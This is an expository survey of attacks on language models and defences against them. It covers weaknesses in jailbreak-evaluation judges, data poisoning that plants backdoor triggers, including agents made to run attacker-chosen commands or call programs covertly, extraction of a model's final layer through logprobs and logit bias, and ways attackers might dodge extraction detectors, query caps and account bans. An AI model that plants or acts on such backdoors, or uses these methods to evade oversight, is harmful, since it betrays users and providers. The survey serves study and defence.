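Llama 3.1 was the most vulnerable of the seven models when responses were judged by refusal phrases, but the second most resistant when they were judged by content. Most of the difference arose because the list of refusal phrases contained only straight apostrophes, so the judge missed refusals with curly ones and counted them as successful attacks. At least 49 such errors account for 19.6 of Llama 3.1's 40.8 points. The two methods give similar totals across all seven models because the errors on different models largely cancelled out.

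Most of the answers the content judge counted as harmful were only partly so, with heavy caveats or missing details. The judge, Phi-4, was also one of the seven models tested, so it judged its own answers. Niloy and Rahaman had not properly checked either judge against human labels, and a first check by a non-expert found much less harm than the content judge did.

The same problem affects the evidence on transfer. Meade and colleagues called the refusal-phrase method used in the 2023 work brittle and replaced it with Llama Guard for their main results, but they used the older method when they reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5. Some of those successes could be answers that avoided the listed phrases without being harmful. Ball and colleagues compared their judge, Llama 3 70B, with people and found 98.65% agreement.

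Even an accurate judge of harm doesn't measure whether an answer is useful to the attacker. Meade and colleagues did not test whether the harmful answers were relevant or helpful, and they cut off each answer after 64 tokens. Chen and colleagues stopped at 96 tokens, and Niloy and Rahaman gave their content judge only the first 500 characters of each answer. A model may agree in its first sentence and then write something vague or wrong. Many of these tests would count that answer as a success, but it would be of little use to the attacker.

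## Triggers planted by writing to the training data

A backdoor attacker creates a weakness in a model by adding training examples that tie a trigger to a chosen output, whereas the attackers described so far search for weaknesses that training has left. Researchers call this poisoning. The attacker must be able to add to the training data and later use the trigger, but needs no gradients, proxy or queries before training.

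An attacker who poisons the training data can choose any phrase as a trigger, even one that ordinary users will type themselves, while an attacker who looks for triggers after training is limited to words that happen to work. But the poisoner has to act before the model is trained, usually without knowing whether the poisoned examples ended up in the training data.

### Fifty examples in a classifier's training set

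Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, made the title of a James Bond film trigger positive predictions from a sentiment classifier. They added 50 examples to a training set of about 67,400, an increase of less than 0.1%. When the added examples mentioned the title, the classifier labelled all 100 negative test sentences about the film as positive. Its accuracy on other text fell by at most 0.1 points, so an ordinary test would not have exposed the attack.

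A developer who noticed the problem could search the training data for the trigger and delete the examples. The researchers therefore also made concealed examples that share no words with the trigger, and 50 of these succeeded 49% of the time. But concealment requires more access. The researchers used gradients from several models they had trained themselves, and they say a real attacker would need some knowledge of the victim's dataset and architecture. Poisoning without gradients or a proxy model is therefore mainly an option for attackers who accept that a search for the trigger will find their examples.

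The concealed examples were still hard to find by other means. The researchers ranked the training sentences by how unlikely they were under GPT-2, and the 622 least likely, about 9% of the total, included only 18 of the 50.

### A near-constant number of documents

Developers pretrain large language models on text from the public web, and earlier studies measured poisoned data as a percentage of that text. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, summarises one of them. Poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data was enough for three of four planted behaviours to survive later training, and 0.001% was enough for the simplest one. If the required percentage were fixed, larger training sets would be harder to poison.

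Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Every size was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and twice that amount. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data and ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 models in total.

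The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A perplexity of 50 means the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

The attack failed on every model with 100 documents but worked at all four sizes with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. In Anthropic's charts, the rise with 250 documents was about 240 for the smallest model and 400 or more for the largest two. With 500 documents, it was between about 355 and 460 for all four, so 250 may be close to the minimum needed for the attack to work on the smallest model.

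The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares that constant number with the constant percentages from the earlier study.

| Model and training set | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.001% | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 71 | 7,100 |
| 13 billion parameters, 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | 1,500 | 155,000 |

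If the attacker had to poison a constant percentage of the training data, the larger set would require about 22 times as many documents. A fixed 0.001% fits neither model's results. It implies that 71 documents are enough for the small model, where 100 failed, and that the large model needs 1,500, where 250 worked. This is only a rough check because the percentage comes from a different experiment. For a training set of 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be about 6 million documents. Whether 250 documents would still be enough at that scale is unknown.

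The main experiment increased model size and training data together. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the dilution of the poisoned documents. Extra runs on the smaller models help separate the effects of model size and data. For the 600-million-parameter model, the attack began to work after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether the model trained on the normal amount of text, half as much or twice as much.

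Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, gave similar results over a wider range. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API to switch to German after a trigger. Success passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted the success rate with

success = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*k*)

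where *n* is the size of the dataset and *k* the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a dataset 100 times larger, at 100,000 examples, needs only about 17% more poisoned examples for 80% success. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

### When clean data matters

Clean data doesn't weaken the trigger's effect, probably because it rarely contains the trigger phrase. Adding a million ordinary documents gives the model few if any examples of what else should follow that phrase.

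An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general has no such advantage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share *ε* of the pretraining tokens and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. It roughly followed

rise ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*

where *C* and *a* are positive numbers that depend on the model and the stage of training. With a fixed number of corrupted tokens, *ε* shrinks as the dataset grows, and so does the damage.

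*SilentCall* (2026) supports the near-constant number of poisoned examples in a different setting. Its 161 fine-tuning runs were meant to make Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model, call an outside program without the user's knowledge. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, even when those examples were nearly half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The share of poisoned data had no consistent relationship with success. The threshold was more than ten times that for switching GPT-3.5 Turbo to German, so a number found for one behaviour and model is a poor guide to another.

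In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), adding clean data made the attack stronger. The attack was meant to make Qwen3-8B answer in German when a prompt mentioned the name Michael. After training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone, the model never did. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned and fell to zero when all of it was. The attack's success therefore can't depend only on the number of poisoned examples. The need for clean data probably does little to protect developers who train on web text, where clean data is always plentiful. A developer who tests suspicious examples by training on them alone could also wrongly conclude that they are harmless.

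### From gibberish to harmful behaviour

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, which is an easy behaviour to plant, because they could measure it during pretraining. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model leak private data. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours, and notes that earlier work found it harder to plant insecure code or to bypass safety training.

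A planted behaviour also has to survive the training that follows. Souly and colleagues simulated this later training and found that it removed most of the effect. They took models poisoned to switch to German and trained them to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the success rate to below 30%, and for the open model Pythia it fell almost to zero. They did not test a realistic training process, and their simulation favours the developer because it targeted exactly the behaviour they had planted.

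Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the most realistic test so far in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to train them as agents that run commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to run a command chosen by the attacker. They counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

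With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model did so on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was ordinary text that could come up in a user's own request, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string that an attacker would have to insert. These figures are for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document. The other kind reached only 3.2% and 0%, respectively.

The attack therefore survived, but 0.1% was about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the rate was 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. A run with 20 times as many documents reached only 0.8%, so chance explains much of the difference at this level. Hu and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues as showing that such behaviours survive later training, but Souly and colleagues say they have not assessed this.

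*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Before that training, poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) was enough for a success rate above 90%. But preference data from the same collection left Hu and colleagues' backdoor almost unchanged. That data concerns harmful requests, so it may correct a planted failure to refuse without affecting a planted command. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hu and colleagues' agents also practised ordinary command-line tasks and kept the backdoor.

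The evidence on model size is mixed too. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the success rate with the ordinary trigger rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 92.7% for the largest. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over another without using a trigger. Fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters but under 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. A preference without a trigger can affect many ordinary answers, so clean training has more chances to correct it.

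### Getting past data selection

Only some of the text on the web ends up in training data. Graf and colleagues estimated how often this would happen to text that outsiders add to other people's web pages, such as comments. They simulated the additions on stored copies of pages rather than posting on real sites. Of the pages they sampled, 3.4% had comments. Plain-text extraction preserved 71.9% of the added passages, and 5.5% of those passed the language and quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%.

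At that rate, an attacker who needs 250 documents in the training set would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automation, but the estimate combines two different kinds of text. Their passages averaged 37.5 words of normal English, while the documents in the gibberish experiment were much longer and contained hundreds of random tokens, so a quality filter may be more likely to reject them. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In a test of such rewriting, the gibberish attack lost its effect, while about two thirds of planted false claims survived. The estimate also leaves out the websites' own protections and covers only one developer's published filters.

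Anthropic argues that the near-constant number of poisoned examples needed is of limited use to attackers, because their main difficulty was always getting text they control into a training set.

### Reading the data and writing to it

Keeping training data secret limits who can read it, but a developer can also limit who writes to it by controlling its sources. Anyone can download SNLI and count its words, but an outsider can't add a sentence pair to the finished dataset. If a company trains on a secret selection of web pages, outsiders can't read the selection, but anyone who publishes a page might contribute to it. Some practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues called their data closed even though most of it came from public sources. They may have been thinking only about who could read it.

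Keeping training data secret does make some poisoning harder. The concealed attack on classifiers relied on knowing the victim's data. Graf and colleagues point out that projects with open data publish their sources and filters, so an attacker can check in advance whether a text would be included. No one has measured how much this helps attackers. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from looking for poison in the data.

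A developer has to know where each text came from to limit what attackers can write to the training data. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues called for provenance records in 2020, and Hu and colleagues now want them treated as part of an agent's security. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, handling comments separately from the main text, and comparing copies of a page over time. All of these measures would also remove some harmless text.

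A filter has to be extremely good to stop an attack that needs only 250 documents. One that catches 99% of poisoned documents raises the number an attacker must submit to 25,000, however large the training set is. That would stop someone who edits pages by hand, but perhaps not someone with automated accounts.

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit first and the developer can then inspect the data and the model. But the developer doesn't know which trigger to look for. Hu and colleagues found that poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model, and that the poisoned models almost never produced the command without the trigger. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which can work even if nobody has found the trigger or the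 documents that planted it.

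## What a provider changes by restricting its API

A company that keeps a language model on its own servers controls what each answer contains, which settings a customer can change, how many requests an account can send and who can open an account. Restricting any of these stops some attacks, makes others harder and has no effect on the rest.

### Hiding the weights

Keeping the weights private rules out a direct gradient search for triggers. An attacker can still search on a proxy model and try the result on the target, or query the target to make a copy of it. Hiding the weights has no effect on attacks that count words in a public dataset, poison the training data or use a finished trigger, because none of these require the weights.

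A provider that publishes no weights may still reveal some of them through its API. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models from ordinary API responses. They describe this as the first attack to extract precise information about a deployed transformer. It combined two seemingly harmless API features, token probabilities and adjustable token biases.

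### How an API gave away a model's final layer

Before a language model picks its next token, it has reduced the text so far to a list of numbers called the hidden state. The final layer turns this list into one score for each token in the vocabulary:

scores = *W* × hidden state

where *W* is a table of weights with one row per token and one column per number in the hidden state. The length of the hidden state is the model's width. The LLaMA models have widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a few thousand numbers determine 32,000 scores.

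As a result, the scores can't vary freely. For example, a hypothetical model has a three-token vocabulary, a width of one and the weights (2, −1, 3). A hidden state of 1 gives the scores (2, −1, 3), and a hidden state of 2 gives (4, −2, 6). Every prompt produces a multiple of the same list, so an attacker can tell from a few lists that the width is one. For a larger model, the attacker collects score lists until every new one is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of independent lists is the width. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, this method gave 2,047.

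The lists also reveal *W*, though not exactly. Someone who sees (4, −2, 6) can't tell whether the weights are (2, −1, 3) and the hidden state is 2, or the weights are (4, −2, 6) and the hidden state is 1. Carlini and colleagues prove that some uncertainty of this kind always remains for an ordinary transformer.

No commercial API they knew of returned all the scores. OpenAI's returned the logarithms of the probabilities, or logprobs, of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers set a logit bias, a number added to the scores of chosen tokens before the model computes probabilities. Developers use it to steer a model towards or away from certain words. A large bias lifts an unlikely token into the top five, where its probability becomes visible. The customer chose the bias and can subtract it again:

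score(token) − score(reference) = log *p*(token) − log *p*(reference) − bias

The reference is a token that is already likely. If the biased token's log probability is −1, the reference's is −3, and the bias was 20, the token's original score is 18 below the reference's. Without the bias, the token would have been about 66 million times less likely than the reference, far too rare to show up in normal use. Each query revealed the scores of four tokens in this way.

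| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of finding the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The width is cheaper to find than the full layer because it takes scores for only slightly more tokens than the width. Extracting the layer takes scores for every token in the vocabulary, since each has its own row. OpenAI confirmed the widths. For the GPT-3.5 models, the researchers estimated the cost of extracting the full layer but did not extract it. The paper's abstract gives a cost of under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is the estimate for the instruct version. The chat version would have cost four times as much.

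The stolen layer helps little in building triggers, because a gradient search has to trace the effect of an input word through every layer, and Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend their attack beyond the last one. They found no immediate practical consequences of knowing the last layer, although they think it might improve other attacks.

### What OpenAI and Google changed

The researchers told the affected companies about the attack in December 2023. According to the paper's accompanying blog post, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its API after a 90-day disclosure period and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited requests that combine a logit bias with logprobs. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models were not exposed.

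The change made the attack more expensive but not impossible. An attacker who can set biases but sees no probabilities can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token, and the bias needed reveals the gap between its score and the top token's. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the attack would cost about ten times as much overall, which would raise the estimate for the GPT-3.5 chat model from $8,000 to roughly $80,000. A competitor could probably still afford that, though a curious outsider probably could not.

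A milder restriction would have protected the model less. The researchers showed that the attack can work even if an API returns only the most likely token's probability and allows only one small, fixed bias. This version needed one query per score, though the recovered scores were much less precise.

A provider could also replace the logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would stop the attack and keep some of the feature's uses. Adding noise to the scores would work too, but it would make them less useful to everyone. The provider could limit the number of biased queries about any one prompt, but an attacker could split the queries between accounts. To enforce the limit, the provider would then have to pool and store all its users' queries, which creates a privacy risk.

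### Which APIs return probabilities in late 2026

The newest models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly don't return token probabilities (logprobs). OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for logprobs unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting, so an attacker who wants logprobs from this family has to use GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna with reasoning switched off.

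Anthropic offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this interface ignores requests for logprobs and logit biases, and the logprobs field in its responses is always empty.

Google announced logprobs for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*) but later withdrew them from newer models. In the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users reported that requests which had worked for Gemini 3 and 3.1 now returned an error. By August 2026, J_Kvt had asked on the same forum whether this was a bug, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*. An unnamed respondent answered that the change was intended and 3.X models no longer return logprobs, although J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google Cloud's *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*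 ("Content generation parameters") has no option for them either.

None of the three companies gives security as the reason in these places. Some of the change may come from how reasoning models produce their answers, so it may not all be a defence.

The logprobs an API returns can reveal details of a system even without a logit bias. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used 20 logprobs from a single answer to identify the number format a model uses internally. The API calculates logprobs by shifting all the model's scores by the same amount, so they tried undoing different shifts until every resulting value was a number that a particular format can represent. They found that GPT-4 used a 32-bit format and GPT-4o a 16-bit one. Rounding logprobs to two decimal places would probably remove this clue, and a customer who only wants to know how confident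 the model is would hardly notice.

Rounding confidence scores would do less to hinder an attacker who is looking for large changes, because a drop from 92% to 55% is just as visible in whole percentages.

### What an attacker loses without scores

Scores matter most for detecting small improvements. Suppose a chat model refuses a request 99.9% of the time, and a change to the wording lowers this to 99.5%. An attacker who sees the probability of a refusal can tell from one query per version that the change helped. An attacker who sees only text will almost certainly get a refusal both times, and would need about 3,000 answers to each version to tell the two rates apart reliably. A search over 650 candidates, roughly the limit that Hayase and colleagues set for each string on a commercial model, would then need about two million queries.

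In practice, hiding scores removes the signal this kind of search relies on. Other attacks on chat models don't need scores. An attacker can still try a finished suffix, or have a language model read each refusal and reword the request.

Hiding a classifier's scores mainly increases the number of queries an attacker needs. On SNLI, label-only attacks were allowed 1,000 queries per input, while the best attack with scores needed 13. Hiding scores also makes copies of the classifier less useful for building attacks, even though the copies remain almost as accurate.

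Researchers reported in 2025 that attackers can use feedback from a fine-tuning service in place of hidden scores. Other research from that year found that a model's plain text answers can serve the same purpose. These findings weaken the case for hiding scores as a defence on its own. Hiding them still removes the easiest source of information, but attackers may not have to guess without it. How much protection remains depends on how many queries the substitutes take.

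Carlini and colleagues also suggested that attackers might infer scores by collecting answers at different temperatures, because the temperature setting changes how often a model chooses its less likely tokens. Anthropic's compatibility interface now rejects any temperature below 1 for Claude 4.7 and later models and treats higher values as 1. This closes that route, whether or not that was the rule's purpose. The Google Cloud page still lists an adjustable temperature.

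### Capping queries

A query cap most affects attacks that collect information about the whole model. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, an attacker would need 68 days to send the 67,349 queries that Krishna and colleagues used to copy a film review classifier. Copying a translation service with 4.5 million queries would take 12 years. Extracting the final layer of ada, which required up to 20 million queries, would take up to about 55 years.

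The same cap would barely slow an attack on a single sentence, and it would not stop a universal trigger that an attacker had found on a proxy. It would also be unworkable for many customers, since a business that classifies its incoming mail may send far more than 1,000 queries a day.

A provider can instead cap only the requests that reveal the most. In the forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level*, a Gemini user reported reaching the daily maximum for requests with logprobs after three calls, and called the feature unusable. At three calls a day, a search over 650 candidates would take at least seven months.

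These figures assume one account. With 100 accounts, the 55 years for ada become about 200 days, so a cap works only if the provider can limit the number of accounts or recognise that they belong to the same attacker.

### Detecting a copy in progress

A provider can also leave the limits high and look for traffic that resembles model extraction. It is hard to identify an attack from a single query, because many extraction attacks send ordinary sentences from Wikipedia or standard test questions. The detector that Liu and colleagues published in June 2026 therefore compares whole batches of queries.

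It first converts every query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then takes a batch of 1,500 incoming queries and a batch of 1,500 past queries from ordinary customers and calculates

difference = similarity within the new batch + similarity within the old batch − 2 × similarity between the batches

where each similarity is an average over pairs of queries. If both batches come from the same kind of traffic, all three averages are about equal and the difference is close to zero. With invented figures of 0.40 within the new batch, 0.30 within the old one and 0.25 between them, the difference is 0.20.

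The researchers compared batches of past queries with each other and set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the results, so a provider needs no examples of attacks to set it. The detector raised false alarms on 0.3% of harmless batches, rather than the 5% this threshold would suggest, probably because it averages 20 comparisons for each new batch, which gives a steadier result than the single comparisons used to set the threshold.

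The tests covered 14 pairings of attack queries with ordinary ones. The detector caught every batch in which attack queries made up at least a quarter of the total, 93.7% of batches with a 10% share, and 59.0% with a 5% share. An older method, based on how unusual each query is, caught 70.5% of batches with a 5% share but raised false alarms on 14.2% of harmless batches. For a provider with ten million queries a day, the older method would raise about 950 false alarms a day, compared with 20 for the detector.

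### Spreading queries over accounts

If the provider pools traffic from all its customers, using many accounts doesn't help an attacker, but the other customers' traffic dilutes the attack queries. Sending a steady 5% of the pooled traffic would still be risky for the attacker. If each batch has a 59% chance of raising the alarm and the batches are independent, the chance of getting five batches past the detector is about 1%.

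At a large provider, however, attack queries would make up a far smaller share of traffic. Someone who spread the 67,349 queries for a film review classifier over a month would send about 2,200 a day. If the provider received ten million queries a day, that would be one attack query in every three batches. Liu and colleagues tested no share below 5%, and comparing batches seems unlikely to detect one this small.

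A provider that checks each account separately avoids the dilution but has fewer queries to examine. In tests on five of the pairings, batches of 100 queries were enough to detect an attack when at least half the queries belonged to it. When the share was 10%, the detector caught only 4.8% of batches of this size. An attacker could therefore hide by mixing ordinary queries into each account's traffic, but would pay for perhaps ten times as many queries. The attacker could instead send fewer than 100 queries per account, but would then need more than 670 accounts for the film review classifier and more than 45,000 for the translation service.

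Choosing less conspicuous queries also helped the attacker a little. In one test, it cut detection at a 5% share from 84% to 70%, but it also cut the copy's accuracy from 76.4% to 67.4%. At shares of 10% or more, the detector still caught everything. Liu and colleagues say an attacker who put more effort into evasion might do better.

The detector's main weakness is its reliance on a record of past traffic. When attack queries made up 5% of the history it treated as normal, the detector flagged 62.7% of harmless batches and caught only 0.3% of batches with the same 5% share of attack queries, because those now looked normal. An attacker who starts querying before the provider sets up the detector could unintentionally contaminate the history in this way.

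### Verifying and banning accounts

Identity checks make extra accounts harder to get, which strengthens both caps and detection. If the provider bans accounts it catches, the attacker loses one with each detected attempt. OpenAI asks developers whose GPT-5.6 applications serve individual people to send a stable identifier for each user with every request. The identifier should let OpenAI tell an abusive user from the application's other customers.

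Bans work best against attackers who search for a jailbreak by querying the target, since every attempt may break the provider's rules. They work less well against attacks on a classifier, because the altered sentences can look like typing errors. An attacker who has built a suffix on a proxy needs only a few queries, and if one succeeds, a later ban can't take back the answer.

Researchers have to take bans into account too. Chen and colleagues tested RL-ATTACK on GPT-5.4-mini but not on GPT-5, Claude or Gemini Pro. They say systematic, repeatable tests on those models are infeasible because the providers ban accounts automatically, and even "a handful of adversarial (policy-violating) prompts" could lead to a suspension. They don't report being banned themselves, and they completed their tests on GPT-5.4-mini, which comes from the same company as GPT-5. Their account is better evidence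 of how the risk of a ban affects researchers than of how often bans happen.

### Limiting fine-tuning

If a provider withdraws its fine-tuning service or hides the feedback that customers get during training, attackers can't use that feedback in place of scores. Hiding the feedback hurts honest customers less than withdrawing the service would, but they need some feedback to tell whether their training is working.

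Limits on fine-tuning have a narrower effect on poisoning. Souly and colleagues planted a trigger in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, but a customer who does this changes only their own version of the model. The danger to others comes from an attacker who slips examples into a company's data before the company fine-tunes a model on it. The company is a legitimate customer with a verified account, so the provider would have to inspect the examples to catch this. Poison in web pages collected for pretraining and triggers built on a proxy never pass through the service.

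### What outside testers lose

An outside tester who uses the public API has the same access as an attacker, so each restriction affects both. If the API doesn't return output probabilities, for example, testers need many more queries to measure rare failures. To be 95% confident that a model gives a certain harmful answer less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 answers with no failures. The provider might count all of these queries as policy violations by the tester's account.

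Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that outside auditors need more than black-box access. When a black-box attack fails, the tester can't tell whether the model is robust, a filter caught the request or the search for an attack was poor. An auditor with the weights could rule out some of these explanations by running a gradient search on the model without the filter. Attackers with a good proxy model may also find triggers that a black-box auditor misses, and the audit would then understate the risk.

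A provider can give auditors more access without opening its public API or handing over any files. It could exempt named testers from bans, show them the model's output probabilities, or run their gradient searches on its own computers and return only the results. These options avoid sharing the weights, which become more likely to leak with each additional person who has access to them.

The work of Carlini and colleagues is a small example of such an arrangement. OpenAI gave them permission in advance and confirmed their results, and they deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI also had a good deal of control. The researchers studied five production models, the only ones they could get permission for, and OpenAI asked them not to publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models. One of the researchers worked at OpenAI.

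Restricting outside research doesn't keep a weakness secret, either. Finlayson and colleagues discovered the same flaw at about the same time as Carlini and colleagues, who conclude that malicious actors would probably have found it too.
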